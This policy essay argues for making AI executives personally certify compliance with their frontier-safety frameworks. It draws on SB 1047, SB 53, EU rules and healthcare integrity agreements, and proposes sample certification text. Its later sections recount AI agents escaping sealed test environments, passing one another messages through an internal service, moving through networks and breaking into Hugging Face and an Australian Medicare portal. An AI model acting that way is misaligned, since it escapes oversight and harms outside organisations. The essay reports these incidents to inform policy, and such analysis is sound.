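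Newsom signed two more bills on 9 September 2026, both concerning outside reviewers. SB 813 allows independent verification organisations to assess AI systems and models. The scheme is voluntary and takes effect on 1 January, according to the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author. AB 1405 sets up a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. A CIA similarly requires the IRO to certify its own independence to OIG every year. As described by these sources, neither California bill requires the assessed company's executives to vouch for anything.

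### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027, follows much the same pattern and also places the duty on the company. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. The Attorney General can sue a company that fails to report or makes false statements, for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

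The new office that will oversee these developers is part of the Department of Financial Services, which already collects personal certifications under its cybersecurity rules. Each year, banks and insurers must file either a certification that they materially complied with the rules or an acknowledgement that they did not. The company's highest-ranking executive and its chief information security officer must both sign the filing. Anyone who wanted to add a personal certification to the RAISE Act could copy this form.

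Illinois went further on outside checks with SB 315, which requires yearly independent audits of large developers from 2028. An auditor's report resembles the IRO's yearly review more than a manager's certification, because it comes from someone outside the company. Auditors of company accounts normally ask management to confirm in writing that it has handed over all relevant records. If AI auditors do the same, executives may have to sign a similar confirmation even if the statute doesn't mention it, though it would go to the auditor rather than the state.

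The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws of all three states as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. It calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. The pace of change is a good reason not to prescribe particular tests, but a weaker reason not to require an officer's signature, because the officer could certify that the company had kept to its own framework, whatever the framework required that year.

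### The European rules

The EU AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep technical documentation. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how to comply. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter write a framework and send the EU's AI Office a report on each model by the time they release it. Under the chapter, they also assign responsibility for systemic risk across the organisation, including oversight by the board or a similar body and assurance from people who do not manage the risk themselves.

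OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. Signing commits the company, but the safety chapter does not require an executive to certify the model reports. The European Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking its duties or giving misleading answers when the Commission requests information. A company with $20 billion in turnover could be fined up to $600 million, by far the largest penalty for a false statement in any of these AI laws.

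Another part of the Act will require a named signer, but this duty does not yet apply. A provider of a "high-risk" system, such as software that screens job applicants, will have to declare in writing that the system meets the Act's requirements. The declaration must include the signer's name, position and signature, and the provider must keep it for the national authorities for ten years. The signer will act on the company's behalf, and the Act's fines will fall on the provider. An AI company could therefore have to produce a signed declaration for a recruitment tool but not for the general-purpose model underneath it.

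### The certification California nearly required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) was a predecessor of SB 53. As amended on 5 June 2024, it would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Every year the developer's chief technology officer, or someone more senior, would have had to certify compliance "under penalty of perjury" to a new state body, the Frontier Model Division.

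The certification had to describe the model's hazardous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone build a weapon that causes mass casualties, and the results of tests for them. It also had to assess the risk that the company's safety protocol would not be enough. The text contained no knowledge qualifier. A developer could claim an exemption from most of the bill's duties, even before training, but it then had to swear to its basis for believing that the model would not have such capabilities.

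Opponents focused on the threat of prison. The start-up accelerator Y Combinator claimed that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse". *SB 1047 What You Need to Know With Anjney Midha*, an interview by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) with one of its partners, warned in its introduction that misrepresenting a model's capabilities could also lead to jail. Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* reported an objection from Chris Lengerich, a start-up founder, that nobody could tell before training whether a model would be hazardous. But under the June text, a developer had to swear to such a prediction only if it wanted the exemption.

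Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote the bill, replied in July with *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (Wiener, 2024). He pointed out that perjury requires a knowing lie, so an honest mistake or a wrong prediction about a model would not qualify. He compared the bill's perjury clause to the one on a driving licence application.

A month later, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) made a more careful version of the objection, conceding that perjury generally requires purposeful conduct. It argued that officers would have to swear to matters of judgement, such as how large a harm the model might "reasonably" cause, and might be prosecuted for leaving out an unlikely disaster. Lawyers would therefore tell companies to list every conceivable risk, making the certifications less informative. The firm cited accounting research in which analysts made worse decisions once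 disclosures passed a certain volume. It also argued that start-ups would suffer more than large companies because they would need outside lawyers.

Wiener was right about perjury. An officer who reports the risks that the company's testers found, and honestly believes the report, has not committed perjury even if the model later does something terrible. The firm's point about padding is stronger because it holds even if no one goes to prison. An officer has more to lose by listing too few risks than by listing too many. Managers who list exceptions under a CIA can instead disclose too little.

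Amendments in August removed the perjury clause. Calvin, a lawyer at a group that supported the bill, lists the changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. The "certifications" became "statements", which would go to the Attorney General instead of the abolished Frontier Model Division and would be subject to ordinary law on false documents. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* stressed that no criminal penalties remained in the bill.

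Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) doubted that the change would matter much. Prosecutors rarely charge perjury and even more rarely win a conviction, because intent is hard to prove, so the clause mostly emphasised that the statement had to be true. Brookings acknowledged that an ambitious prosecutor might have misused the clause, but suggested that a deliberate lie about safety might deserve criminal punishment, given how much harm it could cause.

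As passed, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) was nevertheless stricter than the June text in one respect. It required the statement to describe how the signing officer had verified compliance, list the materials the officer had reviewed and the testing behind the statement, and give contact details for any outsiders the officer relied on. The June text did not require this, and neither do the certifications in the 2026 CIA template. An officer who had checked nothing would have had to admit it or invent a review, and an invented review is much easier to disprove than a mistaken judgement about risk.

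The bill itself did little to enforce this statement. After the August amendments, the state could have collected civil penalties from a developer only for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. For a model that cost $100 million in computing power, the penalties could have reached $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. If a false statement was discovered before any harm, the bill would have allowed at most a court order, in addition to any penalties under the law on false documents.

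The bill also required a yearly outside audit, and the lead auditor had to sign the report. According to the section-by-section summary, an auditor who lied could be fined $50,000 per violation.

Anthropic (2024) told Newsom in a letter on 21 August that the amended bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs. It welcomed the duty to be honest about safety protocols, because nothing then stopped companies from making misleading statements about their protocols or test results. Its main remaining concern was enforcement before any harm had occurred. The letter did not mention perjury, which the amendments had already removed from the bill.

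Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. Wiener's follow-up bill, SB 53, kept the duty of honesty but did not require an officer's statement or an audit. According to the Assembly's analysis, legislators cut SB 53's maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and added the good-faith exception before passing it.

Suppose a company's framework promises to test, before every release, whether the model can help someone make biological weapons. The team skips the test for one model, and the chief technology officer knows. Under the June 2024 text, an officer who certified compliance anyway would have committed perjury. Under the August text, that officer would have had to describe a review that ignored the missing test. SB 53 doesn't require the officer to sign anything, but the company may owe up to $1 million for breaking its own framework and up to another $1 million if it publicly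 claims to have complied.

### The White House accord

Six technology executives signed a safety document with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Alaska Native News' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* lists them as Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, whose companies include xAI.

The one-page accord describes four layers of control, which National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* sets out:

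1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment.
2. An internal team determines whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees both sets of reports and ensures that the company addresses the problems.

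The accord's structure resembles that of a CIA, with the auditor in place of the IRO and the committee in place of the board. A director who signs a CIA resolution vouches for something that has already happened, which OIG can check, while the executives endorsed what companies ought to do, which cannot be checked against past events. The accord does not ask the board committee to reach a written conclusion, and no public agency receives the auditors' reports.

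The document sets no penalties, names no supervising agency and creates no government certification. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a critical commentary, adds that the 308-word document uses "should" throughout and sets no deadlines. Trump called the document "morally binding", while Senator Elizabeth Warren called self-regulation "a recipe for disaster". A company that falsely claimed to have met the commitments could still face the FTC, which was already investigating several AI companies over that year's incidents.

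AI Central also argues that the signatories already had all four layers, so the accord required nothing new of them. The accord could still matter later, because it says that the measures may in time make sense as law. Legislators who took up that suggestion would have to decide whether the executives and the committee should certify the results.

### Who signs off inside the companies

The companies' own safety frameworks give senior people specific roles. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews evidence about a model's capabilities and safeguards and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a designee makes the final release decision, including whether to accept any remaining risk. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them.

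Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has a Responsible Scaling Officer, a role similar to a Compliance Officer's. Under the 2025 versions, this officer and the chief executive jointly decided whether a model's safeguards were sufficient, and the board had to approve changes to the policy. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 around published risk reports. Google DeepMind's framework is less specific and leaves approval to an appropriate governance body within the company.

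These approvals are decisions, whereas a CIA certification is a statement of fact to an outsider. When OpenAI's chief executive approves a release, he accepts a risk on the company's behalf. He doesn't tell a regulator that staff followed every step of the framework, and he breaks no law merely because the people who wrote the framework would have decided differently. The approval does leave a record of who decided and what evidence they had. Richard Scrushy's prosecutors could not produce such a record when they tried to prove what he knew.

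SB 53 can give some of these roles legal force. If a company's published framework requires the chief executive to approve a release, and the company releases a model without that approval, it has broken its framework and can be fined. Much depends on what each company puts in its framework. Anthropic was the first major developer to set out how it would comply, in December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). It used a separate document and kept the Responsible Scaling Policy as its voluntary policy. Breaking a promise that appears only in the voluntary policy is harder to penalize as a breach of the framework, though the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk may still cover what the company says about that promise.

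### Proposals in Congress and beyond

The main federal proposals of autumn 2026 rely on outside evaluators rather than executives' signatures. Anthropic has shown lawmakers a draft bill, summarised in Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), that would require the largest developers to test their models, publish safety plans, protect whistleblowers and report major incidents to the Department of Commerce. Evaluators registered with the department would review each developer regularly and have 72 hours to report any imminent danger of the kinds the bill lists.

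The department could block a model only by persuading a federal judge that the model posed a near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The draft would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, possibly including parts of SB 53. Neither Baker Botts' summary nor the company's comments in The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers* mention a personal certification. OpenAI has endorsed a separate measure that would require third-party reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

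Senator Ron Wyden's Mind Your Own Business Act, a privacy bill introduced in 2019, would have made the chief executives of very large companies certify yearly reports on data protection, with up to 20 years in prison for an intentional falsehood. The bill, which Congress did not pass, would also have required companies to assess the effects of their automated decision systems. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues argued in *Science* in 2024 that governments should hold developers and owners of frontier AI legally accountable for harms that they could reasonably foresee and prevent. They proposed liability for outcomes, which would not require anyone to sign a statement beforehand.

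The case for a personal certification is that the existing duties fall on companies for which $1 million is a small sum, and that before signing, a named officer would need to find out whether the company had followed its framework. The main objection is that AI safety is too immature for anyone to certify. Anthropic made a related point in its 2024 letter, that strategies for reducing risk resembled scientific research problems more than established best practice. It expected that prescriptive rules could start to make sense in as little as two or three years, in 2026 or 2027.

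The two sides are partly arguing about different statements. An officer can check whether the company ran the tests it promised, reported its incidents on time and gave the auditor every result, but nobody can check in the same way whether a model is safe enough to release. Requiring a sworn forecast of safety encourages the padding that Andreessen Horowitz predicted. SB 1047 put both kinds of statement in one document, so objections to the forecasts also counted against the checkable facts. The annual-report certification in a CIA avoids much of this problem because it contains no forecast.

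### The AI rules beside the CIA statements

The table leaves out Illinois, where the audits have not begun, and the federal drafts, whose terms may change.

| Rule or promise | Who signs | What the signer or company states | Who receives it | Consequence of a false statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIA: board resolution | Every director | The board made a reasonable inquiry, and to the best of its knowledge the compliance programme is effective | OIG | Company owes up to $50,000 and risks exclusion; signer risks prosecution |
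| CIA: management certification | Named managers | To the best of the signer's knowledge, the department complies | The company and the United States | The same |
| CIA: annual-report certification | Chief executive and Compliance Officer | The company meets the CIA, and the report is accurate | OIG | The same |
| SB 1047, June 2024 text | Chief technology officer or a more senior officer | The company complies, with the model's hazards and test results | Frontier Model Division | Prosecution for perjury |
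| SB 1047 as passed, then vetoed | The same | The company complies, with an account of how the officer checked | Attorney General | Ordinary law on false documents; penalties under the bill only after harm or imminent risk |
| SB 53 | No named person | The company's framework, its risk reports and its claims to follow them | The public and the Office of Emergency Services | Company owes up to $1 million per violation |
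| New York's RAISE Act | No named person | The company's framework and incident reports | The public and the state | Company owes up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | No named person | The model's risks and the company's safeguards | EU AI Office | Company owes up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (not yet in force) | A named person, for the company | The system meets the Act's requirements | National authorities, on request | Fines on the company |
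| White House accord | Six executives and the president | What controls companies should have | The public | None in the accord |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's own frameworks | Chief executive, at Anthropic with the Responsible Scaling Officer | Approval of a model's safeguards or release | People inside the company | None in the frameworks |

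## Whether personal certification would change what AI companies do

*Sarbanes-Oxley for AI* (2026), a preprint, compares the AI industry with corporate accounting before 2002, because AI developers report on their own models without independent verification or personal liability for misrepresentation. Legislators could adapt the healthcare resolutions and certifications to fill that gap. Whether executives would then behave differently depends partly on the wording, but more on whether anyone can check what they sign.

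### A model certification

In the model below, "framework" means the published document in which a developer sets out how it will manage catastrophic risks. "Regulator" means whichever public agency would receive the statements. Within 30 days after each quarter, the heads of training, evaluation, security and deployment would each sign this text:

> I lead [department] and am responsible for its duties under the company's framework. I have read every audit finding and incident report about my department from this quarter, and the record of every alert after which staff let the work continue. I have asked the people who report to me whether they know of other problems. [Sentence for the department.] To the best of my knowledge, my department also performed its other duties under the framework. I list every exception below. I know that the company and the regulator will rely on this statement.

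The sentence in brackets depends on the department.

| Department | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Training | Every training run that the framework covers had the required monitoring from start to finish. |
| Evaluation | My staff ran every test that the framework requires, and before using any sealed test environment they tried to reach the internet from inside it and failed. |
| Security | My staff investigated every alert that a model had reached a system outside its permitted environment, and recorded who decided whether to stop the work. |
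| Deployment | My staff gave nobody access to a new model, inside or outside the company, before the company had completed the approvals and safeguards that the framework requires. |

The chief executive and the safety officer, who is the counterpart of a Compliance Officer, would each sign a statement on the company's quarterly report:

> I have read this report and the department heads' statements, and I have asked each head about every exception. I believe the report is accurate. To the best of my knowledge, and except as the report describes, the company followed its framework, let the outside reviewer choose which records, systems and dates to examine, and told the regulator and every affected organisation about each incident within 72 hours of discovering it. I know the regulator will rely on this statement.

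Every director would sign a resolution once a year:

> The board has made a reasonable inquiry into how the company follows its framework. We met the safety officer without other executives present, and we read the outside reviewer's report and every exception a department head listed. To the best of our knowledge, each serious failure this year was reported to someone with authority to stop the work, and the company has fixed it or will fix it by the date shown. We do not predict how any model will behave.

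For each exception, the signer must state what happened, when staff first knew, how many runs or systems it affected, and when the repair is due. A signer who finds an error in an earlier statement must correct it within 72 hours. The company may not cut anyone's pay or rating for listing an exception, but may do so for leaving one out.

### Reasons for the wording

The department heads certify duties under the company's own framework because AI has no equivalent of Medicare's billing rules. In California, a large developer can already be fined for breaking its framework, so these duties have legal force.

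Signers of this text must also state what they did to prepare, which the 2026 management certification does not require. A billing head who never opened the audit email could not truthfully sign the text, because he would have to state that he had read the audit. The knowledge qualifier covers only the department's other duties, where nobody can rule out an undiscovered failure.

Each department's sentences name a particular act, like some of the oaths that did best in the experiment by Zickfeld and colleagues. A more practical reason to name the act is that the head of evaluation cannot comfortably sign a sentence about trying to reach the internet without asking who tried to do so.

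In HHS OIG's agreement with Modern Nuclear, the chief executive and the Compliance Officer certify that the company gave the IRO complete and accurate documents. An AI company could meet that requirement even if it hired a reviewer to examine only a single week. The model certification therefore covers whether the reviewer was free to choose what to examine.

The model replaces the undefined word "effective" in the CIA resolution with a narrower conclusion, that bad news reached someone who could act on it. It also lets a director sign with a written dissent, so a single director could no longer block the resolution, but the regulator would learn why that director disagreed.

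Yearly statements would be too slow for department heads, because a developer may have replaced a model by the time anyone certifies how staff tested it. California already collects summaries of internal risk assessments about every three months, so department heads could submit a quarterly statement with them. The board has a year because its inquiry depends on the outside review.

### The conditions that give CIA statements their force

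A well-worded certification would achieve little without the arrangements that surround a CIA. The table compares those arrangements with what frontier AI developers faced in December 2026.

| Condition | In health care | In frontier AI | What could supply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled rules to certify against | Federal programme rules and the CIA | Partly present, in frameworks that companies write themselves | Federal standards |
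| An outside reviewer | The IRO, every year | Partly present, but the company can set the reviewer's task | Mandatory audits, which Illinois will require from 2028 |
| A regulator entitled to the records | OIG, which can inspect without warning | Lacking, except through investigations after an incident | A legal power to demand records at any time |
| A sanction as severe as exclusion | Loss of all federal payment | Lacking | A power to halt a model after a false certification |
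| Signers who can know the facts | Managers, through metrics and staff | Present for specific checks, but not for everything that a model did | Better monitoring and narrower statements |

A billing head checks claims against rules that her company did not write, but an AI executive would certify compliance with the company's own framework, and some frameworks contain few commitments. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Microsoft's framework 0% for escalation procedures after an incident, because it mentioned none, and 25% for having an executive risk officer. An executive could truthfully certify compliance with such a framework even if staff had not told anyone senior about an incident. Certification could also make frameworks worse by encouraging companies to write vaguer commitments, which are easier to certify.

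Standards set by government would remove that temptation. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked Senate leaders for binding standards, and MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* describes Senator Maria Cantwell's proposal that the National Institute of Standards and Technology write them. However, some standards would not suit personal certification. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026), outside assessors would judge whether a company had reduced risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Honest experts could disagree about that, so a false certification would be hard to prove.

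The companies that signed the White House accord have promised to set minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They will write these standards themselves, but Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) notes that voluntary commitments can shape expectations of reasonable conduct, including for companies that did not sign.

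AI companies already undergo outside review, but largely on their own terms. After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July, OpenAI asked the research organisations METR and Redwood Research to analyse only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That left out the warnings OpenAI had received in May and June. An IRO, by contrast, draws a random sample from the whole year. It must let OIG see its working papers, and the company under review cannot use attorney-client privilege to keep information about the review from OIG.

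*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes something closer to the IRO, in which outside auditors with deep access to non-public information would verify developers' safety claims. The accord's signatories have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. The White House's summary of that commitment does not specify who will decide what the auditors examine.

OIG's right to the records is harder to match. OIG can visit unannounced and interview any staff who consent, and the company must keep its records for at least six years. By late August, 15 state attorneys general had asked OpenAI for more details about the Hugging Face attack, and Alabama's had issued a subpoena, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. In *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), Baker Botts expects the FTC's investigation of several AI companies to compel testimony and documents. Officials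 generally use these powers only once they suspect wrongdoing, whereas OIG can check a certification that looks ordinary.

Senators have discussed letting the commerce secretary request proof that developers are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). An agency would also need the resources to review that proof. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* puts the budget of the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models that companies submit voluntarily, at $15 million. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day on reviewing its agents' past conduct, a rate that would use up the center's budget within 30 days.

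Nothing in AI law resembles exclusion. A ban on federal payment would also hurt a developer less than a hospital, since a developer can sell to private customers. The closest equivalent would be an order to withdraw a model. The US government did something like this on 12 June 2026, when an export control directive effectively suspended access to Anthropic's Fable 5 worldwide. Third Way objects that the directive did not result from a systematic evaluation. According to Lawfare, the government later lifted it through informal negotiations. The government can therefore stop a model quickly, but executives have no reason to sign more carefully if the sanction is unconnected to what they sign. Anthropic's draft bill would make halts more predictable by requiring a judge's order, but it would allow them only for risks of mass harm, so a false certification would not be enough to halt a model.

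AI executives may be better placed than hospital managers to know the facts. Testing leaves transcripts of what models did, which software can search. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in July and found three incidents by the second day. OpenAI's much broader review covered about 50 petabytes of data and used around 7,000 dedicated processors. By October, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of incidents. A head of evaluation could therefore find out whether staff had checked a test environment, but might not learn by the end of the quarter everything that models had done from inside it.

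### OpenAI's warnings before the Hugging Face attack

If the model certification had applied from 1 April 2026, statements for the second quarter would have been due by 30 July and those for the third by 30 October.

In May an internal team at OpenAI noticed that agents under test were leaving messages for one another in Artifactory, an internal software service, and had accessed the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to agents using the message board to move through the network. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. When Artifactory failed on 4 July, OpenAI took it offline, revoked credentials and reported the flaw to the supplier. It resumed evaluations on 7 July, and the attack on Hugging Face followed within a week.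 OpenAI (2026) disclosed its agents' role on 21 July.

An honest head of evaluation could not have signed for that quarter without exceptions, because staff already knew that agents had reached the internet from environments meant to be sealed. The head of security could have signed the sentence about alerts if staff had recorded their 27 June decision to carry on after investigating the alert. But the head would have had to read that record before signing, because the text covers alerts after which work continued. Axios attributes the decision to on-call staff and does not report whether any department head knew of it.

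The statement would still have come too late, because the attack was already public by 30 July. The prospect of signing might have made managers more curious in May or June, but that is speculation. A shorter reporting period would not have solved the problem either, since OpenAI's staff had only ten days between the alert and the restart.

A signature tied to the restart might have helped more. Before evaluations resumed on 7 July, the heads of evaluation and security could have been required to certify that they had read the records of every earlier escape, knew how the agents had entered Artifactory, and had tested that the route was closed. They might have signed honestly, since OpenAI had revoked the credentials. But they would have had to read the May and June reports, which showed agents finding one route after another. OpenAI later acknowledged that some early signals "could have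 triggered an earlier response". A restart certification would have shown those signals to people senior enough to delay the work, though they could still have drawn the wrong conclusion.

### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

In the Anthropic case, nobody had warned the company. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) dates the earliest incidents to April. Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access. They did have it, because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside firm that ran the test environments, and neither company knew. Anthropic started its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and stopped all its cyber evaluations that day. It identified the three incidents on 24 July, contacted Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July, and published its account on 30 July.

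If a certification like the one in a CIA had been due at the end of June, the head of evaluation would have signed it in good faith without listing any exceptions, and it would have been wrong. A sub-certification from Irregular would not have helped, because Irregular would also have signed in good faith.

The model certification's sentence about trying to reach the internet from inside the environment might have changed that. Staff who did this check before the first run in April would probably have found the open connection before any AI model used it. Anthropic lists careful validation of all internet access paths among the measures that could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. A head who signed without the check would have made a false statement that the company's own records could expose.

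The sentence was written with hindsight, however. Someone drafting it in January 2026 would have had to guess which assumption would fail. A broader version could certify that staff had tested every claim the company's instructions make to a model about its environment. It would depend less on guessing correctly, but staff would find it harder to apply.

Reading transcripts at random would have been a poor substitute for checking the network, which would have found the fault directly. Only six of the 141,006 runs involved a breach, so a sample of 1,000 would have had about a 4% chance of including at least one.

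### The Medicare portal

An OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, early on 19 June Australian time. OpenAI's security team reviewed past runs and had documented the breach internally by 12 August, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address for cybersecurity tip-offs from the public. The agency noticed the email the next day.

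The signers of the second-quarter statement could not have listed the Medicare breach on 30 July, because staff had not yet found it. They would have had to correct the statement once OpenAI learned of the breach. Under the 72-hour rules, the correction to the regulator and the notice to Services Australia would both have been due by about 15 August, 26 days before the email.

Most of that gain would come from the deadline rather than the signature. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company had waited because it wanted to understand more before speaking to those affected. A fixed deadline that allows partial information would address that reason for waiting. OpenAI has since adopted immediate notification, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), and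 told the inquiry that it would welcome mandatory reporting.

The signature would matter if the company missed the deadline, because the chief executive and the safety officer would have to describe the delay in their statement of 30 October or sign something false. Kwon agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI had not sent the email, so without a named signer an outsider might never have known about the delay.

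### The release that OpenAI shelved

OpenAI also made a cautious decision that autumn, apparently without any duty to certify it. The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September 2026 that the company was shelving the October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

Neither the AI laws in force at the time nor the next day's White House accord appears to have required an executive to certify a release. SB 53 did require OpenAI to follow its own published framework, so the company's legal duty may have played a part. The summer's incidents and the investigations that followed also gave OpenAI reasons for caution, and no public evidence shows how much each of these mattered.

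The decision weakens the case for using certification to make companies run safety tests, since OpenAI ran them and acted on the results. Certification would matter more if a company found the same problem and released the model anyway. If the framework required models to stay within their authorised scope, the head of deployment could not then truthfully sign without noting an exception. Otherwise, the release would not break any commitment, and the head could truthfully sign without one.

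### Practices, outcomes and forecasts

A signer can certify a practice, such as testing every environment for an internet connection, or an outcome, such as the absence of any breach. The signer controls practices, and records can show whether staff followed them, but an outcome may depend on events that nobody has noticed. In June 2026, an Anthropic manager who certified that no model had breached another organisation would have been honestly mistaken. A manager who certified an untested environment as tested would not have had that excuse.

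Statements about practice have their own weakness, because a company can follow every listed practice and still cause harm. The security head's sentence illustrates this, since staff could have investigated the 27 June alert exactly as required and still made a bad decision. If executives certified only practices, they would have a reason to perfect the procedure and neglect the result.

The model therefore also covers past outcomes. Signers must list the failures they know of, and the company must report incidents, but the knowledge qualifier protects signers who could not have known about a failure. The model leaves out forecasts of safety like those in SB 1047 because they encourage padding.

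### Objections and replies

Executives may respond to a certification requirement by avoiding information. The reading list makes this harder, because an executive who has not read the incident reports cannot truthfully sign. But the list does not help if staff stop writing the reports or settle problems in conversation instead. Legislators could add a stricter test of knowledge. The AI Agent Accountability Act, a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, would make developers criminally and civilly liable for failing to adopt reasonable safeguards when they "knew, or had reason to know" of an agent's hacking capabilities, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. If the same test applied to certifications, a manager who ignored an obvious alert could not rely on the knowledge qualifier.

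A related worry is that the blame will fall on someone junior. In the Hugging Face case, the staff on call on 27 June would be the easiest to blame. Under the model, they sign nothing. Their department head is responsible for having read what they decided, and the chief executive has to ask about every exception. A company could still collect sub-certifications and point to them afterwards, as Richard Scrushy's lawyers pointed to his subordinates. The safety officer is more exposed than the on-call staff, because he or she signs the same words as the chief executive but has less power over the company. The officer's main protection is to refuse to sign, which the regulator would see.

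Statements also become routine. Four department heads and two officers signing every quarter would produce 24 statements a year, and lawyers would soon supply standard answers. Mark Zuckerberg signed quarterly certifications, but the FTC still alleged in 2023 that Facebook had breached its privacy order. A regulator could make copying harder by revising the wording for each department every year to reflect recent incidents, and by checking blank lists of exceptions against the company's incident reports. Both remedies require an agency that reads the statements. If no agency does, this is the strongest of the six objections.

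Critics of SB 1047 were right that no officer can honestly swear that a model is safe, and the sample text does not ask for that. The public may still take a signed certification as a guarantee, especially if the company advertises it. Legislators could bar companies from using the certifications in marketing and require them to publish the exceptions alongside the signatures, apart from details that would help an attacker.

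Certification could also make internal reports less candid. Anthropic described its approach to the July incidents as consistent with "a blameless postmortem culture", in which staff can explain failures without fear of punishment. Its public account lists precautions that both it and Irregular could have taken, and lawyers might have removed that passage if it could have supported a case against a named signer. The model reduces this effect by penalising omissions and protecting anyone who lists a failure, but it cannot stop an injured company from using the listed failure in a lawsuit, so some loss of candour seems likely. A regulator could check for this by comparing how many internal incident reports each company produced before and after the rule took effect.

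Finally, able people might decline a job that requires certification. Compliance officers raised this concern when the Justice Department introduced its certification in 2022, and it may matter more in AI, where few people have the necessary expertise. The knowledge qualifier and the right to list exceptions should reassure candidates who mainly fear punishment for an honest mistake. Some would also gain influence, because a safety officer whose signature the company needs every quarter can insist on seeing the records. The company might instead appoint someone less demanding. OIG requires companies to report a change of Compliance Officer within five days, and an AI regulator could require the same, along with a written explanation from the departing officer.
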